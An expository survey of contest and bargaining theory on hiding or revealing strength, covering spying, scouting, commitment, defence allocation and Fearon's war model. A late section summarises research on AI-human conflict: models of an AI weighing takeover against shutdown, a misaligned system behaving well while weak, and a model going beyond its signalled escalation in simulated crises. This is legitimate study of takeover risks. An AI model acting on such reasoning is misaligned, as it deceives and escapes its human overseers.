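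Secrecy gave China a great advantage in battle but removed any chance of deterring the Americans, which Slantchev takes to have been China's goal. The economist Thomas Schelling found this hard to explain, since an early and conspicuous entry might have persuaded the United Nations forces to stop. Slantchev answers that visible troops would have been exposed to a much stronger air force and might have led the United States to commit more to the war. This fits the contest results, in which revealing strength helps when it makes the rival give up. China had good reason to think that the United States would fight harder instead.

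The case is weaker evidence for the bargaining part of the theory. Some historians think China wanted to fight, in which case ordinary military reasons are enough to explain why it hid its army. Others think its threats were credible and Washington misjudged them. Slantchev rejects both views, but the secrecy alone doesn't show who is right.

### Attacks and secret weapons

A group can also show its strength by using some of it. Lapan and Sandler (1993) and Overgaard (1994) modelled the size of a terrorist attack as a signal of the group's resources, which the government can't observe directly. If the government would give in to a well-supplied group but not to a poorly supplied one, a poorly supplied group has a reason to spend heavily on an early attack in the hope that the government will overestimate its resources.

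A fixed budget limits this kind of bluff. Suppose a group has either 4 or 10 units of resources. An attack that uses 5 units proves that the group started with 10, but it also uses up half of them. An attack that uses 3 proves very little, since the group may be poor or may be rich and saving its resources.

*Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022) argues that strong states can lower the risk of war by deliberately making their own forces less effective. This signals strength because a strong state can fight better under a handicap than a weak one can.

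The choice between showing and hiding strength is hardest with secret weapons, because some stop working once the enemy knows about them. Green and Long study how states make this choice during long peacetime competitions in *Conceal or Reveal?*. A state that reveals such a weapon may impress its rivals but gives them a chance to develop countermeasures. If it keeps the weapon secret, its rivals will act as though the weapon didn't exist.

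Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal these capabilities. Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could duplicate it and if the adversary probably could not counter it. Both conditions reduce what the state loses by revealing. If they are right, the weapons a state shows off are probably a biased sample of what it has, since it has most reason to hide the ones a rival could easily defeat.

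A state may also reveal a weapon to make its rival waste money. An essay in War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of two American stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, among the successful uses of selective disclosure against the Soviet Union. According to the essay, such disclosures aim to make adversaries doubt their existing weapons and waste resources on new ones that won't help them in the long run. In the contest models, a rival's effort is always a threat, so a side reveals its strength only to reduce that effort. But by revealing a weapon, a state can gain even if its rival spends more, provided the money goes to the wrong things.

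## What the visible side can do: spy, probe and commit in the open

A side whose strength is common knowledge can't bluff about it, but it can spy on a rival whose strength is hidden, watch how that rival performs in a smaller contest, or commit to a large effort before the rival moves.

The worked figures in this section are original calculations unless a source is named.

### Spying that is only partly accurate

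In *Spying in Contests*, Chen (2017) gives the example of Procter & Gamble, whose staff searched a competitor's rubbish for information about its shampoos. Chen's model is an all-pay auction between two sides. Each side places either a high or a low value on the prize and knows only its own value. Before the contest, each privately receives a report, which may be wrong, on the other's value.

Both sides do best when these reports are only partly accurate. Chen's 2019 paper *Information Disclosure in Contests*, which shares its title with the 2014 paper mentioned earlier, gives formulas for a prize that is worth 2 or 1 to each side with equal probability. They produce these payoffs:

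| Chance that a report is correct | Each side's average payoff |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.250 |
| 65% | 0.306 |
| 80% | 0.293 |
| 90% | 0.274 |
| 100% | 0.250 |

The gain comes from saved effort. Average effort falls from 0.625 with no information to 0.569 with a report that is 65% accurate, and the side that values the prize more still always wins an uneven contest. A side that values the prize at 2 exerts 1.00 on average with no information, 0.67 after a "low" report and 1.21 after a "high" one. For a side that values the prize at 1, the corresponding figures are 0.25, 0.33 and 0.06.

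Perfect spying reduces average effort a little further, to 0.563, but it changes who wins. Both sides then randomise their effort, as in any all-pay auction with public values, and the side that values the prize less wins a quarter of the uneven contests. The value lost in those contests cancels the whole saving in effort.

Chen also found that a side can gain from being spied on. It knows its own value, so it can guess what its rival has learned and predict how hard the rival will work. If the cost of spying rises steeply enough with accuracy, both sides buy partly accurate reports and are better off even after paying for them.

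The two sides would not save this money by exchanging partly accurate information, because in every equilibrium at least one side discloses nothing. Each would prefer its own disclosure to be less accurate, because an evenly matched rival is then more likely to be discouraged. Chen offers this result as a reason why espionage is common and voluntary sharing is rare.

Partial information helps less reliably when both sides hear the same report. In the 2019 paper's example, a regulator could double each side's payoff to 0.5 by announcing only whether both values are low. It would make things worse if it instead announced "high" every time the two values were equal and half the time when they differed. On hearing "high", the sides would usually be right to think themselves evenly matched, and total effort would rise from 1.25 to 1.44.

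In both papers, each side has a secret, so each can spy and be spied on. A visible side has no secret for its rival to discover, so it can get only part of the gain from two-way spying.

### Scouts or soldiers

Even when a rival's strength is known, spying can reveal what the rival is doing with it. In *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024) studied a problem from the Dutch Ministry of Defence about drones that spot enemy troops on their way to a battlefield. Both budgets are public, but one side has scouts. On each front, the scouts have a fixed chance of seeing exactly how much force the rival has sent. If they see it, the scouting side can match that force, which is enough to win, or send nothing and save its resources.

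Let b be the scouting side's budget divided by its rival's, and u the chance that the scouts see the rival's force. The scouting side's share of the fronts is

- b if b is no larger than u
- (b + u) / 2 if b is between u and 1
- 1 − (1 − u)² / (2(b − u)) if b is larger than 1

| Scouting side's relative budget | u = 0 | u = 25% | u = 50% | u = 75% | u = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
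| 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 84% | 92% | 97.5% | 100% |

A side with half its rival's budget can double its share by spotting half of the rival's forces. It uses its whole budget to match every force it sees and abandons the other fronts. Better scouting brings no further gain because the weaker side has nothing left to act on what it learns. The rival responds to heavy scouting by sending the same force to every front, so there is nothing to discover.

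Scouts are worth more to a stronger side. For a side that is outnumbered but can still match every force it sees, raising the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth as much as adding forces equal to 1% of the rival's budget. For a side with twice its rival's budget and no scouts yet, the first percentage point is worth three times as much as those extra forces. The rival also gambles more when outnumbered, leaving more fronts empty so that it can send larger forces to the rest.

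Brethouwer and colleagues asked how a side should divide its money between scouts and forces. Suppose matching the rival's whole budget costs 1 and guaranteed detection costs c. If c is below 1, the side should buy both from the start. If c is above 1, it should buy only forces until its budget is fairly large, and then shift some of that money into scouts. A budget of 1 + c is enough to win every front.

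These results depend on two assumptions that favor the scouting side. The first is that the last few points of detection require no more resources than the first few, although complete information is usually the hardest to get. The second is that scouts are never deceived. A rival that could send decoys would make the scouting side waste its forces, and a rival that is good at hiding its strength may also be good at using decoys.

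### When it is better not to be known to know

In the contests discussed so far, a side's rival knows how well informed that side is. Being well informed can then put the side at a disadvantage, because the rival adapts.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give a simple example in which an AI system advises a defender. There are two equally likely situations, A and B. The defender can guess which one is real or decline to guess, and at the same moment an attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. A wrong guess costs the defender 10 and gives the attacker nothing. The other payoffs are as follows, with the defender's first:

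| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Without advice, guessing is too dangerous, so the defender declines. The attacker expects this and plays R, and the defender gets 3. If the AI system knows the situation and can tell the defender privately, the defender will always guess, because guessing correctly is better than declining whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects this and switches to L, and the defender gets 2. The defender would therefore be better off if everyone knew that no adviser existed, even though the advice is accurate, free and confidential.

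The information alone raises the defender's payoff by 1, but the attacker's response lowers that payoff by 2. If the defender could receive the advice without the attacker suspecting it, the attacker would still play R and the defender would get 4.

The lottery contest shows the same difference between secret and open knowledge. When the hidden side's unit cost is equally likely to be 2 or 8, a visible side with a unit cost of 1 earns 0.625 on average without knowing the type, and slightly less if both sides know that it knows the type. If it learns the type while its rival still thinks it is ignorant, its average payoff rises from 0.625 to 0.709 and its chance of winning from 75% to 82%. The weaker type still gives up, so a token effort beats it. The stronger type exerts 0.125, and the visible side's best reply is 0.229.

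So a visible side has good reason to keep its sources secret, even when its own strength is public. This advantage lasts only until the rival suspects it has been discovered and stops behaving as though it were hidden.

### Watching an early round

An easier way to learn about a rival is to watch it compete for something minor, but a strong rival may realize it is being tested and hold back.

*Repeated Contests with Asymmetric Information* (Münster, 2009) models two sides with hidden strengths that compete twice and can see each other's first effort. An able side sometimes makes little effort in the first round so that its rival will relax in the second. Compared with two unrelated contests, total effort falls and both sides earn more on average. But the prize sometimes goes to the side that values it less, because its more determined rival may be holding back to seem weak.

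In a version where only one side's strength is hidden, the two possible unit costs are again 2 and 8, and the second prize is k times as large as the first. If the strong type fights normally in the first round, it earns 0.250 but reveals its strength, so it earns only 0.111k in the second. If it imitates the weak type, which gives up, it earns nothing in the first round and 0.309k in the second. Holding back earns more in total when k is above about 1.27.

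The visible side can work this out too, so a quiet first round becomes weaker evidence that the rival is weak. If the strong type holds back half the time, a quiet round lowers the visible side's estimate that it is strong only from 1/2 to 1/3. That makes pretending less rewarding. The strong type therefore holds back some of the time when k is between 1.27 and 1.6, and all of the time when k is larger. (This assumes that the weak type simply does what is best for it in the first round, and that the visible side would treat any unexpected effort as a sign of strength.)

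When the second prize is twice the first, the visible side learns nothing from a quiet round. It still benefits from the strong type's pretence, because it wins 89% of first rounds instead of 75%. Its total payoff over both rounds is 2.04, compared with 1.875 if it couldn't watch the first. The strong type gives up most of the early prize to avoid being discovered, and earns 0.59 in total, compared with 0.75 if it weren't watched.

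If the visible side took the quiet round as proof that its rival was weak, it would win the second contest only 67% of the time instead of 75%.

A test should be more informative if its prize is large compared with what comes later, or if the rival doesn't realise that the test and the later contest are connected. In either case, the rival has little reason to hold back. A small test before a decisive contest is the least informative kind, because a strong rival loses little by deliberately failing it.

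In less extreme cases, early effort still reveals something about a side's ability. *Two-Stage Contests with Private Information* (Kubitz, 2023) studies a contest in which the larger effort always wins. Able sides want to look weak and less able ones want to look strong, so some sides of different ability behave alike in the first stage. Even so, a better early performance never lowers the rival's estimate of a side's ability, and sometimes raises it.

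Catepillán, Figueroa and Lemus (2025), in *Signaling in dynamic contests with heterogeneous rivals*, analysed a challenger of hidden ability who faces two visible incumbents in turn, again in contests where the larger effort wins. The second incumbent sees only who won the first contest. Because both sides in that contest randomise their efforts, the result never reveals the challenger's ability for certain.

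If the second incumbent is strong, a strong challenger makes less effort in the first contest in order to look weaker. It still wants to win, but winning is worth less to it than in a single contest. Catepillán and colleagues show that this works like a higher unit cost. A challenger with a unit cost of c behaves in the first contest as though its cost were

c / (1 + W − D)

where W and D are the payoffs it expects in the second contest after a win and after a defeat. For example, if winning the first contest would lower its later payoff by 0.2, the first prize is effectively worth 0.8, and a unit cost of 1 becomes 1.25. If the second incumbent is weak, a weak challenger has the opposite incentive. It wants to discourage that incumbent by winning, so it works harder than it would in a single contest.

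The first incumbent adjusts to these incentives. When one incumbent is strong and the other weak, this adjustment hurts the challenger more than misleading the second incumbent helps it, whichever it faces first. The challenger would therefore rather fight both at once and reveal nothing. When the incumbents are equally strong, facing them one after the other may help the challenger. So a visible side with several groups may learn more if the groups differ in strength and can make the rival face them in turn.

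How much a result shows about a challenger also depends on the incumbent's strength. Beating a weak incumbent is poor evidence of strength, since a weak challenger could probably do it too. Losing to one is much more revealing, but if a strong incumbent is next, the loser may be a strong challenger who was holding back.

### Committing to effort before the rival moves

The visible side can choose an effort large enough that its rival's strength matters less, instead of trying to learn that strength. Dixit's result that a favourite gains by committing to extra effort carries over to a hidden rival if the visible side can bear the effort needed to discourage every likely type of rival.

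With a prize of 1, a hidden side with a unit cost of c gives up, as before, once the visible side's effort x satisfies

x ≥ 1/c

When the hidden side's cost is either 2 or 8, an effort of 0.125 deters the weak type and an effort of 0.5 deters both. In simultaneous play, a visible side that values the prize at 1 exerts only 0.125. Committing to an effort of 0.5 would guarantee victory but reduce its payoff from 0.625 to 0.5.

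Whether that guarantee is worth buying depends on how much the visible side values winning. Call this value v, and keep the prize worth 1 to the hidden side. For v of at least 1, the visible side's effort in simultaneous play is

½ · (v / (v + 1))²

This never reaches 0.5, however large v is. If the visible side can commit first, its best effort is v²/8 for v between 1 and 2, and 0.5 for any larger v.

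| Visible side's value for winning | Effort, simultaneous → committed | Chance of losing, simultaneous → committed | Payoff, simultaneous → committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 → 0.125 | 25% → 25% | 0.625 → 0.625 |
| 1.5 | 0.180 → 0.281 | 20% → 12.5% | 1.020 → 1.031 |
| 2 | 0.222 → 0.500 | 17% → 0% | 1.444 → 1.500 |
| 4 | 0.320 → 0.500 | 10% → 0% | 3.280 → 3.500 |
| 10 | 0.413 → 0.500 | 4.5% → 0% | 9.132 → 9.500 |

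Full deterrence beats simultaneous play once the value v is above about 1.62, and it is the best commitment once v reaches 2. When v is 10, the visible side can remove the remaining risk with only about a fifth more effort than it would exert anyway.

The visible side can't get the same result by planning to exert 0.5. If the hidden side gave up, the visible side could win with a token effort and would want to hold back the rest. The hidden side would expect this and compete after all. The effort therefore has to be visible and hard to reverse. A fortification that is already built works much better than a promise of more effort later.

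Not knowing the rival's type makes commitment less valuable. If a visible side that values the prize at 1 knew which type it faced, committing would raise its payoff from 0.444 to 0.5 against the stronger type and from 0.790 to 0.875 against the weaker one. When it doesn't know, it gains nothing by committing in this example, because an effort large enough to deter the stronger type is more than it needs against the weaker one, which it faces half the time.

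### Rivals that a commitment does not deter

The guarantee holds only if the visible side is right about the strongest rival it might face. Suppose it exerts an effort of 0.5, expecting the hidden side's unit cost to be 2 or 8, but that cost is actually 0.5. The hidden side then matches its effort and wins half the time. Deterring such a rival would take an effort of 2.

A mistake about the hidden side's stakes has the same effect. If the prize is worth V to the hidden side, the condition becomes

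x ≥ V/c

A rival with a unit cost of 2 that values the prize at 4 is just as hard to deter as one with a unit cost of 0.5 that values it at 1. A side fighting for its survival might value the prize so highly that no effort the visible side could manage would make it give up.

Preparing for an unlikely but much stronger rival takes a lot of effort. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the hidden side's cost is 0.5, and otherwise it is 2 or 8. With an effort of 0.5, the visible side loses 2.5% of the time. Exerting more than 0.5 is worthwhile only if it values winning at more than 40, and deterring every type is worthwhile only if it values winning at 80 or more. It might well value winning that much in a conflict with catastrophic stakes, but it would still have to recognise that the unlikely type is possible.

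The success function determines how badly a commitment fails if it is slightly too small. Against a rival with a unit cost of 2, a visible effort of 0.4 still wins 89% of lottery contests. In an all-pay auction, the rival can exert slightly more than 0.4 and win every time. Showing its effort first therefore hurts the visible side in an all-pay auction, unless it is sure that the effort is large enough.

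Deterrence by effort also requires the rival to have a better use for its resources than fighting. In a fixed-budget contest it has none, so it keeps fighting however strong the visible side is. A large visible force can still reduce the share of fronts the rival wins.

### Publishing or concealing defences

A defender with several targets to protect can publish how it has divided its protection among them or keep the division secret. Publishing gives the attacker useful information, but it can also steer the attacker towards less important targets.

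Suppose a defender divides its protection between two sites, and each site's probability of surviving an attack equals its share of the protection. The defender loses 10 if the main site falls and 2 if the minor one does. An attacker values the sites at 3 and 2 and can attack only one. If the defender publicly puts just over 60% of its protection on the main site, the attacker prefers the minor one, and the defender's expected loss is about 1.2.

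With a secret division, the expected loss rises to 1.67. If the attacker never struck the main site, the defender would want to move its protection to the minor one, making the main site attractive again. In equilibrium the attacker therefore strikes the main site one time in six. Publishing the division commits the defender to it, which prevents that shift.

Uncertainty about the attacker reduces the advantage. If the attacker is equally likely to value the main site at 3 or at 6, the defender has to put 75% of its protection there to turn both types away from it. The defender's expected loss is then 1.5, still below the 1.67 it would expect under secrecy. But an attacker that valued the main site at 20 would strike it anyway, and the defender's expected loss would rise to 2.5. Like the commitment to effort, this plan can fail against a type of attacker the defender didn't consider.

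In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) studied a contest in which the attacker sees the defences but the defender doesn't know which targets the attacker prefers. They found that the defender may do best to leave a site undefended, because protecting one site makes attacks on the others more likely.

Some protection, such as a single guard, can't be divided between two sites, and an attacker who knew where the guard was would go to the other site. The defender can publish the odds and hide the result, for example by announcing that the guard will spend three quarters of all nights, chosen at random, at the main site. This keeps the benefit of commitment without revealing where the guard is on a given night.

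Even a sound plan may be worth hiding from an attacker with limited ability to plan. In a zero-sum conflict, where one side's loss is always the other's gain, the defender's best plan guarantees it a certain result even if the attacker knows the plan. But the defender might do better than that against an attacker who can't work out its own best plan. Mattsson and colleagues prove that, in almost every such conflict, an attacker who knows the defender's best plan can compute its own relatively easily. Publishing the plan could therefore remove the defender's chance of a better result.

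Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, pointed out that a defender who adds protection to a vulnerable site may reveal the vulnerability to attackers. The defender may then do better to divide its protection as though it didn't know which sites were weak.

Proof of strength can cause a similar problem. In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. If the attacker can't tell which type it faces, it chooses a minor attack, and the defender gets a payoff of 2 either way. Now suppose an AI adviser publicly proves that the defender is strong whenever this is true. The attacker then stays away from a strong defender, which gets 3. But when the adviser is silent, the attacker infers that the defender is weak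 and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

As in the earlier cases of unravelling, the defender could avoid this loss only by committing to silence before anyone knew whether it was strong.

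## Hidden strength and the choice between settling and fighting

The two sides in the contests so far had to compete, but real rivals can often reach an agreement instead. Two companies can settle a lawsuit, or two countries can agree on a border, and each side keeps what it would have spent on fighting.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why countries so often fail to settle. In his example, two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning it all. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The same reasoning applies when the sides are unevenly matched. If one side would win with probability p, both do better than war if that side gets a share p of the prize and the other gets the rest, because each receives its average winnings without paying for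 the fight.

The argument assumes that the prize can be divided and that neither side enjoys gambling. Fearon thought indivisible prizes were rarely what prevented a settlement, since rivals can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. But a settlement that is better than war may still be a bad one. A side that holds the whole prize today could lose a large part of it if a rival becomes able to fight for it.

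The worked figures in this section are original calculations unless a source is named.

### Secrets and promises

Fearon found two convincing reasons for rational sides to fight. A side may have private information about its strength or willingness to fight and a reason to misrepresent it, or it may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

A commitment problem of this kind can cause a war even if nothing is hidden. Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war this year costs each side 0.05 and decides who gets both prizes. The declining side's chance of winning a war falls from 60% this year to 10% next year.

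Attacking now is worth 1.15 to the declining side. If it waits, the rising side can give it at most the whole of this year's prize, worth 1, and will offer it only 0.05 next year, because fighting will then be worth only that much to it. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.05, so the declining side attacks. The rising side would promise more for next year, but it would have no reason to keep the promise. Better information can't prevent this war, because both sides already know everything.

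### A rational gamble on war

Private information has a different effect. Suppose the visible side offers the hidden side a share of a prize worth 1. If the hidden side refuses, they fight, which reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. The hidden side would win with probability 0.1 if it is weak and 0.4 if it is strong, so its expected payoff from fighting is 0.05 or 0.35 respectively. The table shows what the visible side gets, assuming the hidden side accepts any offer at least as good as fighting.

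| Visible side's offer | Payoff if the rival is weak | Payoff if the rival is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (safe) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 (low) | 0.95 | 0.55, after a war |

If the rival is strong with probability q, the low offer earns 0.95 − 0.40q on average. This is more than 0.65 whenever q is below 0.75. A visible side that thinks its rival is 70% likely to be strong should therefore make the low offer, even though this carries a 70% chance of war.

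The low offer saves the visible side 0.30 if the rival is weak and loses it only 0.10, the two sides' combined cost of fighting, if the rival is strong. Raising that cost makes the visible side more careful, but the cost has to be very high when a strong rival is unlikely. With a 5% chance of a strong rival, the safe offer is better only if war would cost the visible side more than 5.65 times the value of the prize.

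### Why the strong type can't just say so

A strong rival would like to avoid this war by announcing its strength, but a weak rival would make the same claim to raise its share from 0.05 to 0.35. As in the earlier contests, a claim that can't be checked therefore carries no information. Fearon proved that in a more general version of this problem, announcements change neither the offer nor the risk of war, as long as the side making the offer doesn't randomise.

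A second offer doesn't solve the problem either. Once its rival has refused 0.05, the visible side would prefer to offer 0.35, because it knows that the rival is strong. But a weak rival that expected this would refuse the first offer too.

The strong type may have no reason to prove its strength, even if it can. The visible side never offers more than it has to, so the strong type gets 0.35 whether it proves its strength or fights, and the visible side keeps the whole gain from avoiding war. Suppose proof requires revealing a secret method, which lowers the strong type's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.2. The visible side would then offer only 0.15, so the strong type does better to keep its secret and fight. A visible side that wants proof may therefore have to promise more than the minimum. For example, if proof doesn't lower the strong type's chance of winning, promising 0.40 to any rival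 that proves its strength would leave both sides 0.05 better off than a war would, provided the visible side kept its word.

Fearon's main example of hidden strength is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own largely untested army. Japan repeatedly offered compromises in 1903, but Russia saw no need to accept them. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of the army, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped Russia defend against it.

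Fearon was less sure how often hidden strength causes wars. If it often did, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that the opponent is stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often change their minds about how willing an opponent is to fight. He therefore suspected that disagreements about strength might come more from the limits of leaders' reasoning than from secret information.

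### Hidden strength is harder to settle than hidden costs

In the offer problem, one side makes a single final offer. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay asked whether any other procedure, such as mediation or several rounds of talks, could guarantee peace. They required only that either side could walk away at any point.

Whether two sides can always avoid war depends on what is hidden. If they know who would probably win but not how much the other minds fighting, they can always settle by giving each side a share of what is in dispute equal to its chance of winning. If strength is hidden and fighting would do little harm to either side, no procedure can rule out war.

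In the offer problem, a procedure that always ended in peace would have to give the weak and strong types the same share, or the weak type would imitate the strong one. The strong type would accept no less than 0.35, which leaves the visible side with at most 0.65. But fighting is worth 0.85 − 0.30q to the visible side on average, so it would fight rather than settle if q were below two thirds.

Fey and Ramsay show that an outside party can sometimes solve this problem by subsidizing a settlement. If q is 0.5, fighting is worth 0.70 to the visible side, so a subsidy of 0.05 for settling would be just enough.

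### When the cost of fighting isn't fixed

Models with a fixed cost of war leave out each side's choice of how much to spend. Sjöberg (2014), in *Settlement under the threat of conflict*, replaced the fixed cost with the lottery contest in which only one side's value for the prize is secret. An outsider proposes a division of the prize, and if either side rejects it, they compete for the whole prize. Because the settlement divides the prize itself, the results also apply to hidden ability.

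A division that everyone accepts exists only if the visible side's average payoff from the contest and the strongest hidden type's payoff add up to no more than the whole prize, with each payoff measured as a share of the prize's value to that side. In one of Sjöberg's examples, the visible side values the prize at 100 and the hidden side values it at either 25 or 150. No division can guarantee peace once the chance that the hidden side has the lower value exceeds about 80%. At 90%, the visible side expects an easy contest and wants 60% of the prize, while a hidden side that values the prize at 150 expects an unprepared opponent and wants 45%.

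This can't happen in the two-type model if the visible side is at least as strong as both types. In the earlier example of a hidden underdog with a unit cost of 2 or 8, the visible side expects 0.625 from the contest and the stronger type expects 0.250. Everyone would therefore accept any division that gives the hidden side between 25% and 37.5%.

A contest also makes refusing an offer less attractive. Suppose that, in that example, the visible side makes the offer and treats a refusal as a sign of strength. After a refusal, it would raise its effort from 0.125 to 0.222, which would lower the stronger type's payoff from fighting to 0.111. The visible side can therefore secure peace by offering 0.111. Offering next to nothing is better only if the chance of facing the stronger type is below 20%, because the effort spent in a contest with that type would use up 44% of the prize.

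Sjöberg assumes instead that the visible side learns nothing from an unexpected refusal. The stronger type would then hold out for 0.250, but at even odds the visible side would still do better to grant that.

Fighting uses up a lot of the prize in these contests, so rational sides have much more reason to settle than in the original offer problem. More uncertainty about the hidden side's strength has no clear effect on the chances of a settlement. In Sjöberg's main case, it makes the contest worse for the side whose strength is known but better for the side whose strength is hidden.

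He applies the model to the waters off Lofoten in Norway, where the oil is worth an estimated 105 billion kroner and the fishery about 25 billion. If a study found that fishermen and tourists valued the unspoiled sea more than the oil companies had assumed, both sides would expect less from a lobbying battle and could more easily agree on compensation. More generally, settling becomes easier when a visible side that expects to win learns that its rival is probably stronger than it had thought.

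### Would humans and AI systems agree on who would win?

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies Fearon's framework to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Goldstein argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win.

Part of his argument is that AI capabilities are hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. Humans have little insight into how AI systems reach their decisions, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations. Humans and AI have also never fought a war, and such a war might take place mostly over computer networks and at speeds humans can't follow. Even familiar weapons are a poor guide to how it would go, since a biological weapon might do nothing to an AI system.

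Goldstein recognises that none of this makes the two sides disagree. They might be equally unsure and arrive at the same odds, so they could still settle. He therefore adds that humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence in very different ways. Humans may also be overconfident, because many of them doubt that an AI system could ever be a real opponent. He also thinks bluffing may have a larger effect than usual when neither side can judge strength well.

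When fighting costs each side 0.05, a fairly small disagreement about who would win can prevent a settlement. If an AI faction thinks it would win 40% of the time, it wants at least 0.35. If humans put its chance at 25%, they will give up no more than 0.30. If the estimates are reversed, the faction will accept 0.20 and humans will give up as much as 0.45, so a settlement is possible. Disagreement prevents a settlement only when the faction's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate by more than 0.10, the two sides' combined costs. Goldstein gives a reason to expect humans, but not AI systems, to be too optimistic.

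The remedy also depends on the source of the disagreement. If the faction knows something that humans don't, proof could bring their estimates together, and Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities. If both sides have the same evidence but read it differently, more evidence may not help. For this case, Goldstein recommends AI systems that analyse information in similar ways to humans.

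He also expects commitment problems, because AI systems would probably keep getting stronger. They would then be like the rising side in the two-year example, and full knowledge of their current strength wouldn't be enough to keep the peace.

### Could AI systems prove their strength?

One reply to Goldstein is that AI systems might be able to prove facts about themselves that states can't. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a way for countries to prove their strength without giving away military secrets. Each country sends a general to inspect the other's weapons and then negotiate, and a hypothetical pill controls whether the generals can remember what they saw. An AI inspector might not need a pill, because a copy of it could examine the secret, report only how strong the other side is, and then be erased.

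Both sides would have to trust the inspector, which is difficult if one of them suspects that AI systems are secretly working for the other. But the inspector wouldn't need to rule out every hidden resource. In the offer problem, the low offer leads to war only with the strong type, so it is enough for that type to prove what it has.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers AI systems that can make commitments others can verify, for example with tools that reveal how a system works internally. The model leaves out private information, but DiGiovanni doesn't expect including it to change which ways of preventing conflict look most promising. Even without private information, two AI systems can end up in conflict if one commits to demanding 50% of a resource and the other 70%. Proving strength would therefore not be enough to guarantee peace.

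Today's AI systems offer little reason to trust their unverified statements. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports on several leading models in simulated nuclear crises. Claude, Anthropic's model, acted as it had signalled 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than it had signalled 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% of the time at high levels. An opponent that learned to trust it early on would have been badly misled later. These signals were about intent in a simulation, so they are only indirect evidence of how an AI system would describe its strength in a real conflict.

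### Learning from a limited fight

Another reply is that fighting reveals strength. Fearon notes that a rising state may seek a war to show that it is more powerful than others realise.

Suppose the visible side fights a limited clash with its rival before making an offer. A strong rival wins the clash 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. If both types were equally likely beforehand, a rival that wins is strong with probability 0.8, which is above the 0.75 threshold, so the visible side makes the safe offer. Full war now happens only if a strong rival loses the clash, which lowers the risk of war from 50% to 10%.

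The clash raises the visible side's average payoff only from 0.75 to 0.76, even before subtracting what that side loses by fighting. The gain is small because the visible side sometimes makes the safe offer to a weak rival that got lucky in the clash. A strong rival may also lose on purpose if it expects a more valuable contest later. And the clash has to stay limited. If the first serious fight with an AI faction decided everything, humans would learn its strength too late to settle.

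### Confrontation and restraint

Some recent formal work assumes away the problem of hidden strength. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI system that earns a reward in every period until humans shut it down, and that can take control permanently by giving up a fixed amount of reward once. Takeover always succeeds, and each side knows the other's incentives. If the system values each period's reward at 99% of the previous period's and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per period, it takes control whenever that amount is below 48.75 periods' worth of reward. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible with a system that loses nothing by confrontation, because humans who foresee a takeover will try to shut it down first.

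This result holds only if the two sides don't settle. If takeover would cost the system 40, humans could prevent it by lowering the chance of shutdown to 0.5% per period, which reduces the threshold to about 32. They would have to accept weaker control over the system and convince it that they would keep the chance of shutdown that low. But if humans can't observe the cost, a system for which takeover would cost 60 has a reason to claim that it would cost 40, and humans face the offer problem again.

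Hidden strength also matters if a takeover can fail. If failure meant shutdown, the same system would attempt a takeover only with at least about a 51% chance of success, even if the attempt had no other downside. A misaligned system with a 40% chance would cooperate for now, so its good behaviour wouldn't show whether it was aligned.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a similar problem between states, in which intentions are hidden instead of strength. If the United States seemed about to gain overwhelming power from AI, its rivals might attack first unless it could convince them that it wouldn't use that power to threaten their survival. A promise that requires sacrifice is weak evidence of good intentions, because an aggressive state might accept almost any sacrifice now in order to dominate later. A state's intentions could also change once it had the power.

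These objections apply at least as strongly to an AI system that behaves well while it is weak. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make the feared action very difficult or impossible whatever the state's intentions. They add that rivals may not need complete reassurance, since the rivals are uncertain whether such power is achievable at all. With a misaligned AI faction, though, humans could rely on a foreclosure guarantee only if they knew enough about the faction's abilities to be sure it couldn't get around the guarantee.

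## What people do in contest experiments with hidden strength

The models of contests and settlements assume that each side correctly works out its best plan. Economists study how people actually behave by running contests in laboratories, usually with students playing for small amounts of money. Players tend to spend much more than the equilibrium amount even when nothing is hidden, so the useful comparison is between their behavior when strength is hidden and when it is known.

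### Lottery contests with private costs and values

In laboratory lottery contests between two players, hiding costs has made little difference to spending. Players spent about the same against a rival they knew had the same unit cost as against one whose cost they didn't know, though in theory they should spend more against the known equal. They also spent too much at every level of cost. In contests between four players, those with high costs did spend more when they knew that everyone else's costs were just as high.

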